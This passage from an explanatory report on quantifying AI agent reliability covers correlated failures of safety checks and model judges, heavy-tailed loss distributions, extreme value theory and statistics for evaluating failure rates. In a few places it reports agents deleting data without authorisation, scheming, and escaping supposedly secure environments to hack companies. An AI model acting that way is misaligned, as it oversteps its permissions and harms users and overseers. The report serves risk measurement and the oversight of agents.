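This is one of twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Robustness is the share of performance that survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how bad the breaches are. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

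They tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Overall reliability improved only slightly, and less than accuracy did. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rate, improved noticeably. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The results may not carry over to other work, because there were so few customer-service tasks and each benchmark used only one software set-up. Consistency also doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent that deletes the wrong folder every time would get a consistency score of 1.

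*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, splits error into squared bias, the part that repeats in every run, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. If an agent wrongly deletes a file in half of its runs of a task, its error of 0.5 is half bias and half variance. If it does so in every run, the error is all bias. Across multiple-choice questions, coding and safety tests, the share due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The models tested date from summer 2025 or earlier, and the method needs tasks with a known right answer.

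The distinction affects the choice of safeguard because averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues caution that averaging may be impractical when actions are irreversible, so the office agent would have to compare several proposed actions before it deletes anything.

### When two checks miss the same failure

Suppose two checks review every deletion, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If the misses are independent, one dangerous deletion in 10,000 gets past both checks.

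Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading folder name that fools both. Of 10,000 dangerous deletions, each check misses 100. Ten of these are the same for both. The remaining 90 coincide only by chance, in about 90 × 90 / 10,000 = 0.81 cases. Both checks therefore miss 10.81 in 10,000, or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the independent figure. For a miss rate p and a shared fraction β, the formula is

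P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If the agent attempts 100 dangerous deletions a month, independent checks would let through one in about eight years. With the shared cause, it is one in about nine months. Adding a third check that the same cause also defeats hardly helps:

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
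| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

Engineers call this common-cause failure and the shared fraction the beta factor. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted the beta factor to software in digital control systems. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies it to three language-model agents that vote, and adds that the vote-counting component can also fail, so adding agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below that component's.

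An analyst who knows only the correlation ρ between the two checks' errors can use an exact formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to language models:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both miss rates at 1% and a correlation of only 0.1, this again gives 0.11%.

Dependence instead lowers the risk when any single failure is enough to cause harm, as *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out. If a task has two steps that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1.99% when they are independent and 1.89% with the same shared cause, because the two failures occur on the same task more often.

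### One fault in every copy

Copies of the office agent share their faults. Suppose the company expects an average of one loss a month. This average could arise from independent losses alone. It could also arise if independent losses average 0.9 a month and a shared fault, such as a bad update, occurs in one month out of 1,000 and destroys 100 clients' records.

| | All losses independent | A tenth from a shared fault |
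|---|---|---|
| Expected losses a month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a month without loss | 37% | 41% |
| Chance of ten or more losses in a month | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The shared fault makes a month with ten or more losses about 9,000 times as likely, yet ordinary months look slightly better. Three years of records have a 96% chance of containing no sign of it. The company therefore has to look for shared faults in the design, for example by checking what a single update can reach. It can limit their effects by releasing each update to a few copies first.

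Event counts that vary more than a Poisson model predicts are a warning sign. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* examined how often test drivers or the cars themselves ended self-driving mode in California. The monthly counts for Waymo and Pony AI varied two to three times as much as a Poisson model predicts, while those for Cruise and Zoox varied about as much as predicted. Clustering is one possible explanation for the extra variation.

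### How often different models make the same mistake

A second check that uses a different company's model can still make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share errors on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

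Later studies looked at whole panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51, where independence predicts fewer than one. The number of independent votes that n correlated judges are worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Copies of one model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

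*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) derives a beta factor of about 0.46 from Kohli's result, assuming that each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If the same beta factor applied to the office agent's checks, adding a second check would only cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.46%.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Suppose there are four questions, and model A is wrong on questions 1 and 2 while model B is wrong on 1 and 3. If model C is wrong on 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If C is wrong on 2 and 3 instead, they never all fail on the same question. Every pair shares exactly one error in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are identical. Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That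 is about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations, though the estimate has a wide margin of error because it rests on only 17 cases.

Majority voting can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98%.

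*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, because some questions are hard for every model. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. Whatever the baseline, the company needs to know how often both checks miss, including when they miss because a folder is hard for every model.

How much a different model family helps depends on how rare the errors are. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. When errors are this common, much of the overlap is due to chance. If the same correlations held for checks that each miss 1% of failures, correlation would account for nearly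 all joint misses, and switching families would cut them by about 27%, from 0.37% to 0.27%. These studies measured wrong answers to test questions, so the correlation for rare, severe failures remains unknown. The company can estimate it by planting dangerous deletions and counting how many get past both checks.

### Correlated test runs

Test runs can depend on each other too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. If the second is higher than the first, failures come in bursts.

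A clean test record is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when failures come in bursts. Suppose each failure of the office agent has a 90% chance of leading to another on the next task, perhaps because a corrupted index stays in place. Bursts then average ten failures, so for the same overall failure rate, they begin a tenth as often as independent failures would. If failures were independent, a clean run of 3,000,000 tasks would support an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. With these bursts, it supports a bound of only one in 100,000.

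Salako and Zhao show that when the analyst doesn't know how strongly failures depend on one another, a record without failures sometimes gives less confidence than one with a few. Suppose the office agent is either good or bad. A good agent fails independently once in a million tasks. A bad agent fails once in 1,000 tasks on average, but in bursts of about 100,000 failures. The good agent has a 5% chance of completing 3,000,000 tasks without failure, and the bad one has a 97% chance because a burst rarely begins. An analyst who initially gave the agent a 10% chance of being bad should raise that to 68% after 3,000,000 tasks without failure. A single failure followed by a success would nearly rule out a bad agent, since a bad agent almost never fails just once.

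Salako and Zhao find that long runs without failure eventually lower confidence, as in the earlier calculations, unless the assessor starts with enough confidence. They also find cases where assuming independence does no harm. The company can bring its test closer to such a case by drawing tasks at random and restoring the agent's files and memory before each one. The simple bound then applies to the test, but the test can't show how failures will cluster in real use, where files and memory carry over between tasks.

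## Theory and data: how large the losses can be

So far each of the office agent's losses has had a fixed size, such as $50,000 for one client's records. Real losses vary. Destroying the files of a client who kept copies costs little, while destroying the evidence in a lawsuit could cost millions. A frequency-severity model therefore combines two distributions, one for the number of failures in a period and one for the size of each. The total loss is

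L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

where N is the number of failures and each X is one severity. If N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the severities are independent of N and of one another, then

mean of L = λ × E[X] and variance of L = λ × E[X²],

where E[ ] stands for the average over the distribution.

Large losses contribute far more to the variance than to the mean because the variance depends on the square of the severity. The three scenarios from the start were 100 restored files a month at $50 each, one client's records at $50,000, and a one in 1,000 chance of losing the $50 million shared archive. Together they give an expected loss of $105,000 a month. The archive accounts for 48% of that mean and 99.9% of the variance. The standard deviation is about $1.6 million, 15 times the mean, although losses in most months are nowhere near that large.

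### Three shapes of severity

An exponential distribution with mean m gives a loss above x the probability e^(−x/m). A Pareto distribution starts at a minimum loss x₀ and falls as a power of the size:

P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α.

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. A cutoff Pareto follows the Pareto curve up to some scale c and then falls much faster. One common form multiplies the Pareto probability by e^(−(x − x₀)/c).

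Suppose losing a client's records costs $50,000 on average. The table compares an exponential distribution with that mean, a Pareto distribution with the same mean and an exponent of 1.5, and the same Pareto distribution with a cutoff at $1 million, which lowers its mean somewhat.

| Loss exceeds | Exponential | Pareto | Cutoff Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 16 |
| $1 million | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 465 | 1 in 1,240 |
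| $10 million | practically never | 1 in 14,700 | 1 in 318 million |

The two Pareto columns are almost identical at $100,000, where the company would have most of its data, but differ by a factor of about 20,000 at $10 million. The exponential gives the highest risk of the three at $100,000 and by far the lowest above that.

Exponential and Pareto distributions also differ in how far large losses exceed a threshold. Losses above $1 million average $1.05 million under an exponential distribution with a mean of $50,000, and $3 million under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5.

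### When a sample average misleads

Under a Pareto distribution, each doubling of the loss size multiplies the probability of a loss at least that large by 2^(−α). Losses between $2 million and $4 million are rarer than losses between $1 million and $2 million by the same factor, but twice as large on average, so their contribution to the mean changes by a factor of 2^(1−α). If α is above 1, the contributions shrink with each doubling and add up to a finite mean. If α is 1 or less, they never shrink, and the mean is infinite. The same argument with squared losses shows that the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less.

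No company can suffer an infinite loss, so an infinite mean only describes how averages behave within the range where the power law holds. With an exponent of 0.8, recording ten times as many losses typically raises the average by about 78%, because the larger sample usually includes much larger losses.

Averages also mislead when the mean is finite but the exponent is close to 1. In a Pareto distribution, the largest share q of losses carries a share of the total equal to

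q^(1 − 1/α).

With an exponent of 1.1, the largest 0.1% of losses account for 53% of the total. A record of 1,000 losses has a 37% chance of containing none that large, in which case its average is about 47% of the true mean. Halving the error of an average takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, eight times as much with an exponent of 1.5, and 2,048 times as much with an exponent of 1.1.

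### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory studies the largest observations directly. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. If that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as n grows, the shape must be one of three types:

- Gumbel, for distributions such as the exponential, the normal and the cutoff Pareto above, whose tails fall faster than any power
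- Fréchet, for tails that fall as a power, such as the Pareto
- reversed Weibull, for many distributions with a fixed upper limit.

A single formula covers all three, with a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ (the Greek letter xi):

G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

Positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, and negative ξ gives the reversed Weibull. As ξ approaches zero, the formula approaches the Gumbel type. For a Pareto distribution, ξ is 1/α.

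The type determines how fast the record loss grows. Under the exponential severities in the table, the typical largest of 100 losses is about $230,000, and the typical largest of 10,000 is about $460,000. Under the Pareto, the figures are about $360,000 and $7.7 million. ("Typical" here means the size that one loss in n exceeds.)

Using only the maximum of each year wastes data, so analysts often keep every loss above a high threshold u. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem states that for the same wide class of distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold nearly follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

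P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The analyst estimates σ and ξ from the losses above u. A return level then follows directly. The 100-year return level, for example, is the loss that the company should exceed once in 100 years on average, which means a 1% chance each year. If M is the expected number of losses above u in that time, the level is

u + (σ/ξ)(M^ξ − 1),

or u + σ ln M when ξ is zero. Suppose the office agent causes one loss a month, a tenth of the losses exceed a threshold of $100,000, and σ is $60,000. In 100 years the company should expect 120 losses above the threshold.

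| Shape ξ | 100-year return level |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | $285,000 |
| 0 | $387,000 |
| 0.5 | $1.29 million |
| 0.8 | $3.48 million |

The answer depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate. With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k. The company would need 25 years to collect 30 such losses. If it then estimated ξ at 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.04 to 1.04, which includes both a tail with a fixed upper limit and a tail with an infinite mean. Lowering the threshold adds data, but the theorem may then no longer apply.

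*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies the theory to probabilities rather than money to forecast rare outputs.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Two measures summarise a loss distribution for people who set budgets or limits. The 99% value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss stays within at least 99% of the time. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

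Suppose the company compares two set-ups for its agent. Under both, it has a 95% chance of losing nothing in a given month and a 4.5% chance of losing $100,000. In the remaining 0.5% of months, it loses $200,000 under the first set-up and $10 million under the second. The 99% value at risk is $100,000 for both. The expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of months. The company loses $100,000 in half of those months and the larger amount in the other half, so the expected shortfall is $150,000 for the first set-up and $5.05 million for the second.

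Value at risk can also understate risk when a company assesses its systems one at a time. If each of two independent agents has a 0.6% chance of losing $10 million in a month, the 99% value at risk of each is zero. Together they have a 1.2% chance of at least one such loss, and their joint value at risk is $10 million. Expected shortfall avoids this problem, since it is $6 million for each agent alone and about $10 million for the two together.

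However, calculating expected shortfall requires a good estimate of the tail. For a Pareto distribution with exponent α, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times the value at risk. This multiple is 3 when α is 1.5 and 11 when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, expected shortfall is infinite.

### The cost of mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions

Real data on the severity of agents' mistakes is scarce. The most direct evidence comes from Apollo Research, which studies misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what developers and users intend. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) estimates the cost of agent mistakes across 25,400 of Apollo's coding-agent sessions. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the estimated cost, and the costliest 1% accounted for 20%.

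A Pareto distribution, with or without a cutoff, fit the costs best, and an exponential fit much worse. Scheurer and colleagues extended both Pareto fits to 254 million sessions, 10,000 times as many as in the data. The costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 with the cutoff and about $760,000 without it, a 76-fold difference between two curves that both fit the existing sessions well.

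The following check is not part of the study and uses only its two published shares, 57% of the cost in the top 10% of sessions and 20% in the top 1%. An exponential distribution would put 33% in the top 10% and 5.6% in the top 1%, so the real costs are far more concentrated. A pure Pareto distribution covering all sessions matches the 57% share if its exponent is about 1.32, but it then implies 32% for the top 1%, well above the observed share. A sample of this size tends to miss the rarest losses, which lowers the top share slightly, but a rough correction for this only reduces the Pareto's 32% to about 30%. The observed tail is therefore lighter than that of the matching Pareto.

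The two shares don't determine which curve is right, because other distributions match them too. One is a lognormal, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. Its tail is heavy but falls faster than any power law, so its mean and variance are finite. Another is a Pareto with an exponent of 1.83 that applies to about a third of sessions, while the rest cost nothing.

| Distribution | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | Growth of typical largest cost with 10,000 times as many sessions |
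|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 33% | 5.6% | 1.9 times |
| Lognormal | 57% | 19% | 14 times |
| Pareto for a third of sessions | 57% | 20% | 150 times |
| Pareto for all sessions | 57% | 32% | 1,060 times |
| Observed | 57% | 20% | unknown |

The second and third rows fit the two shares about equally well, but their growth factors differ tenfold. Choosing between them would require data on individual session costs, especially the largest few, and even those might not be enough.

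### Whether harm can rise as misbehaviour becomes rarer

Developers have recently reported less frequent misbehaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Scheurer and colleagues argue that total harm can still grow, because tests and training mostly target common failures that do little damage.

An update can reduce the number of failures and still raise the expected loss. Suppose an update to the office agent cuts restorable deletions from 100 a month to 10 but raises permanent losses from 1 to 1.2. The number of failures falls by 89%, while the expected loss rises from $55,000 to $60,500 a month.

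The session data gives a similar result. The cheapest 90% of sessions accounted for 43% of the estimated cost. If a developer removed every mistake from those sessions and changed nothing else, the average cost per session would fall by 43%. If use then doubled, the total cost would be 14% higher than before.

Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured how much OpenAI's own researchers use coding agents, valuing that use at the prices outside customers pay. At that pace, the average loss from mistakes per unit of use would have to halve about every month to keep total losses constant. But few other users are likely to resemble researchers at a leading AI company, and the dollar value of use is only a rough measure of how many tasks the agents do.

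Severity can rise too. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of public incidents, argues that the harm from a given tendency to misbehave depends on the tasks and resources people entrust to agents. An agent that deletes the wrong folder once in a million tasks does more damage after it gains access to the shared archive. The size of the loss does not depend on whether the agent was scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal the user did not set. According to the study, its more severe incidents, such as deleted databases, may have come from misread instructions instead.

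Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an analysis of AI insurance. Measures of models' honesty and harmlessness have improved, while the worst incidents appear to have become more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. But a new record does not show that a typical incident has become worse, because the largest loss on record grows with the number of incidents even if the distribution of severities stays the same. If severities follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, ten times as many incidents make the typical largest loss 4.6 times as large.

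The coding sessions alone do not support the stronger claim that rare events dominate the total. The costliest 1% accounted for only a fifth of the cost. Extending the curves beyond the data changes little. Sessions more extreme than one in 25,400 add less than 2% to the expected cost under the Pareto with an exponent of 1.83, and about 9% under the Pareto with an exponent of 1.32. Rare events could dominate only if the tail is heavier than these sessions suggest, or if the worst incidents arise in some way that ordinary sessions do not capture.

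The second possibility is realistic. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Nobody could estimate the cost of such an attack by fitting a curve to routine coding mistakes.

### The case against extrapolating

Every loss has some upper limit. An agent cannot destroy files that it cannot reach, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns, although the harm to its clients may be greater than that. A limit makes the mean loss finite, but the mean may then depend mainly on where the limit is. For example, losses might follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and an exponent of 0.8. If every loss above the limit is counted as equal to the limit, the mean is about $16,000 with a limit of $1 million and about $75,000 with a limit of $1 billion.

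Researchers also have very few severe cases from which to estimate a tail. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% caused mostly local and reversible damage. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, fell into the most severe class. In one of them, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it.

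A count of 11 is compatible with an expected count from about 5 to 20, so the frequency is uncertain by a factor of more than three. The sizes of losses are even harder to estimate. With 11 losses above the threshold and a true ξ of 0.5, the estimate of ξ would have a standard error of about 0.45. Collections of incidents that users chose to report contain more severe cases, such as the 121 in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, but people are more likely to report severe incidents than minor ones.

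Apollo's figures are also estimates, not amounts anyone paid. Random errors in estimated costs spread the distribution out and make the tail look heavier. Suppose the estimated costs follow the lognormal, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, whatever the true cost. The true share of the costliest 10% would then be about 50% rather than 57%, and that of the costliest 1% about 15%. Errors can also make the tail look lighter, for example if the estimates leave out damage that appears only weeks later.

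Counting costs by session also hides shared faults, such as the bad update that destroys 100 clients' records. The session data would contain 100 medium-sized losses, but the company would suffer one loss of $5 million. Trout and colleagues note that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many companies at once. An analyst therefore has to group losses by cause before estimating the largest event.

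Extending a curve to 10,000 times as many sessions also assumes that the new sessions resemble the old ones. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and they doubt that models based on past losses can keep up with that growth.

The company has more control over the maximum possible loss than over the data. If each copy of the agent can open only one client's folder at a time, no single task can destroy the shared archive, whatever the shape of the tail. Releasing each update to a few copies first similarly limits the loss from a fault that all copies would share.

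## Controlled tests: estimating failure rates and setting limits on them

A controlled test gives an AI system a fixed set of tasks and counts its failures. Suppose the office agent wrongly deletes a file, usually one that staff can restore, in 25 of 500 test tasks. The estimated failure rate is 5%, but a different 500 tasks would probably have given a different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. For a failure rate p̂ measured on n tasks, the standard error is then

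√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The agent's standard error is 0.97 percentage points, so the interval runs from 3.1% to 6.9%.

### Different questions and repeated runs

A language model can handle the same task differently each time, so the estimate varies for two reasons: which tasks the test happens to contain, and how each run happens to go. With K runs of each task, the variance of the estimate is

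(variance between tasks + variance between runs of one task / K) / n.

If every task has the same 5% chance of failure, running each of the 500 tasks ten times cuts the standard error of the estimated failure rate from 0.97 percentage points to 0.31. If the agent always fails on the same 5% of tasks, the extra runs leave the standard error at 0.97. An analyst who counted all 5,000 runs as independent would report about 0.31 in both cases.

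Most systems fall in between. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four runs per question halve the variance, but no number of runs removes more than two-thirds of it. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are, because the test would then measure a different system from the one in use. When the company compares two versions of its agent, it can reduce the variance without extra runs by giving both versions the same tasks and analysing the difference on each task, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty.

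The claim being made determines whether the error bar should include uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The office company needs generalized accuracy because next month's tasks will differ from the test tasks.

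NIST also separates variation between repeated runs of the same question from variation between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table set, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from one question to another. On the fallacy set, the pattern was reversed. A tester with money for more runs should therefore spend relatively more of it on new questions for the table set and on repeats for the fallacy set.

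### Related questions

Test questions often come in families, such as several questions about one passage. If the model misreads the passage, it may fail all of them. For families of m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect, the same one that reduces correlated judges to fewer independent votes:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the agent's 500 tasks come from 50 clients, with ten tasks each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is then 3.7, so the test gives about as much information as 135 independent tasks, and the interval widens to 1.3% to 8.7%. Miller found that accounting for families of questions in real reading-comprehension and multilingual tests made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large.

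Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing a test from very few families. Scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual formula gave 95% intervals of the same width in both cases, but in the second case they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

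More careful analysis afterwards is of limited help, because ten templates contain little information about how much templates differ. Resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%. On a set of coding tasks, resampling whole software projects gave 0% coverage when all 40 tasks came from one project. Qiu raised coverage of the average score on these concentrated tests to at least 93% by estimating ρ from earlier results on other questions or other systems and widening the intervals accordingly. ρ was typically about 0.04 for the coding projects, much lower than for the templates, so a company should measure ρ for its own tasks instead of using a figure from different ones.

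### Small tests and few failures

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the rule on simulated evaluations with known answers. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval,

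[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For a test of 20 tasks, the methods give these 95% intervals:

| Failures | Bell curve | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | about 0% to 16% |
| 1 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 1% to 24% |

Bowyer and colleagues spread their true rates evenly between 0 and 1, but safety tests look for rates near zero. If the true rate is 0.1% and the test has 1,000 tasks, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The bell-curve interval then contains only zero and misses the true rate. Overall, the interval contains the true rate about 63% of the time.

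### Pooling information across kinds of task

Suppose the company tests ten kinds of office task, 30 times each. Folder clean-ups fail three times, three other kinds fail once each, and the remaining six never fail. Estimating each rate separately gives 10%, 3% and 0%, each from very little data. Pooling all 300 results gives 2% for every kind, which ignores real differences between them. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives estimates between these extremes, an approach called partial pooling. It assumes that the ten failure rates come from a common distribution and uses all the results to estimate how spread out that distribution is.

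If the common distribution is Beta(a, b), the estimated failure rate for a kind of task with k failures in n tests is (a + k)/(a + b + n). A simple fit to the ten counts gives a ≈ 1 and b ≈ 48. The estimate for clean-ups then falls from 10% to 5%, and the estimate for the kinds that never failed rises from 0% to 1.3%. If the counts had been more alike, the model would have moved the estimates closer together.

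The same structure can have more levels. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) models runs within test items and items within larger groups, and uses the statistical model's uncertainty at each level to decide when to stop testing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, compares separate and pooled models of its five tasks and chooses a pooled one based on how well each predicts left-out data.

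Pooling helps most when an analyst extrapolates from a few runs. An agent that succeeds in all of ten runs may still have a true success rate of 95%, which would give it only a 5% chance of succeeding in 60 straight runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimated the chance of 60 straight successes from ten runs per task. Modelling the tasks' success rates jointly reduced the average error to 5 percentage points, from 12 with a simple estimate. For predictions about no more runs than the test had observed, the simple estimate was better on two of the three datasets.

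The main safety risk of pooling is that it can make an unusual hazard look ordinary. If clean-ups really fail 10% of the time, the pooled estimate of 5% is half the true rate. The company should therefore report the separate counts beside the pooled estimates, and run more clean-ups before relying on the 5% figure.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All of this assumes the tester knows which outputs were failures. In large tests, another language model usually grades the outputs. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are failures, and the grader catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good outputs. The measured failure rate is therefore 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false.

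Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches (its sensitivity), and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags (one minus its specificity). The reported rate is

r = sθ + f(1 − θ).

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that f matters far more than s when failures are rare. Halving the grader's misses would barely change the 1.09%, while halving its false flags would lower it to 0.59%.

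Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model graders:

θ = (r − f) / (s − f).

With the exact values, the formula recovers the true 0.1%. But the company has to estimate s and f by having people check a sample of the grader's labels, and at low rates a small error in f ruins the result:

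| Estimated false-flag rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

A sample of 1,000 good outputs would estimate f only to within about 0.6 percentage points. Getting within 0.02 points would take about 950,000 human-checked outputs, and people who had checked that many could get a more precise answer by counting the failures directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval along with the correction to show this uncertainty.

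A better grader does not fully solve the problem. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected estimate is proportional to 1/J², where J is s − f. Here J is 0.89, close to the ideal of 1, but the correction is still useless because false flags outnumber failures ten to one.

The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a batch of customer transactions, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Because r is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity.

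Testers can also introduce error by measuring the grader's mistakes on one system and using them to correct the results for another. Suppose the old agent fails 1% of the time and the new one 0.8%, but the new one writes in an unfamiliar style that raises the grader's false-flag rate from 1% to 1.5%. With the correction measured on the old agent, the new agent appears to fail 1.36% of the time, so the company would reject the safer version.

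A company that only needs to show that the failure rate is below a limit can adjust the limit instead. The rule in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit of 0.1% on real failures into a limit of 1.089% on flags. But the grader would still flag 1% of a perfect agent's outputs, so the test has to distinguish 1% from 1.089%. Even if the company knew the grader's error rates exactly, a perfect agent would need about 82,000 graded tasks to have an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence. With a perfect grader, 2,995 tasks without a failure would be enough.

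Having people review every flag is usually better. For the 100,000 outputs above, that means 1,089 reviews. If people confirm 90 failures and the grader catches 90% of all failures, there are about 100 failures in total. To make this estimate, the company needs to know the grader's sensitivity, which it can measure by planting failures in the test.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample and checking whether a test has enough items. It mostly concerns what models can do, and leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, which is what a failure rate measures.

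### From the test mix to real use

A test with excellent graders and thousands of independent tasks can still misestimate a system's failure rate if its mix of tasks differs from real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates this with a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, and one with the opposite mix measures 86%. For photographs in Germany, where the paper puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the system's accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester can calculate this figure by weighting the accuracy for each animal by that animal's share of the photographs in real use.

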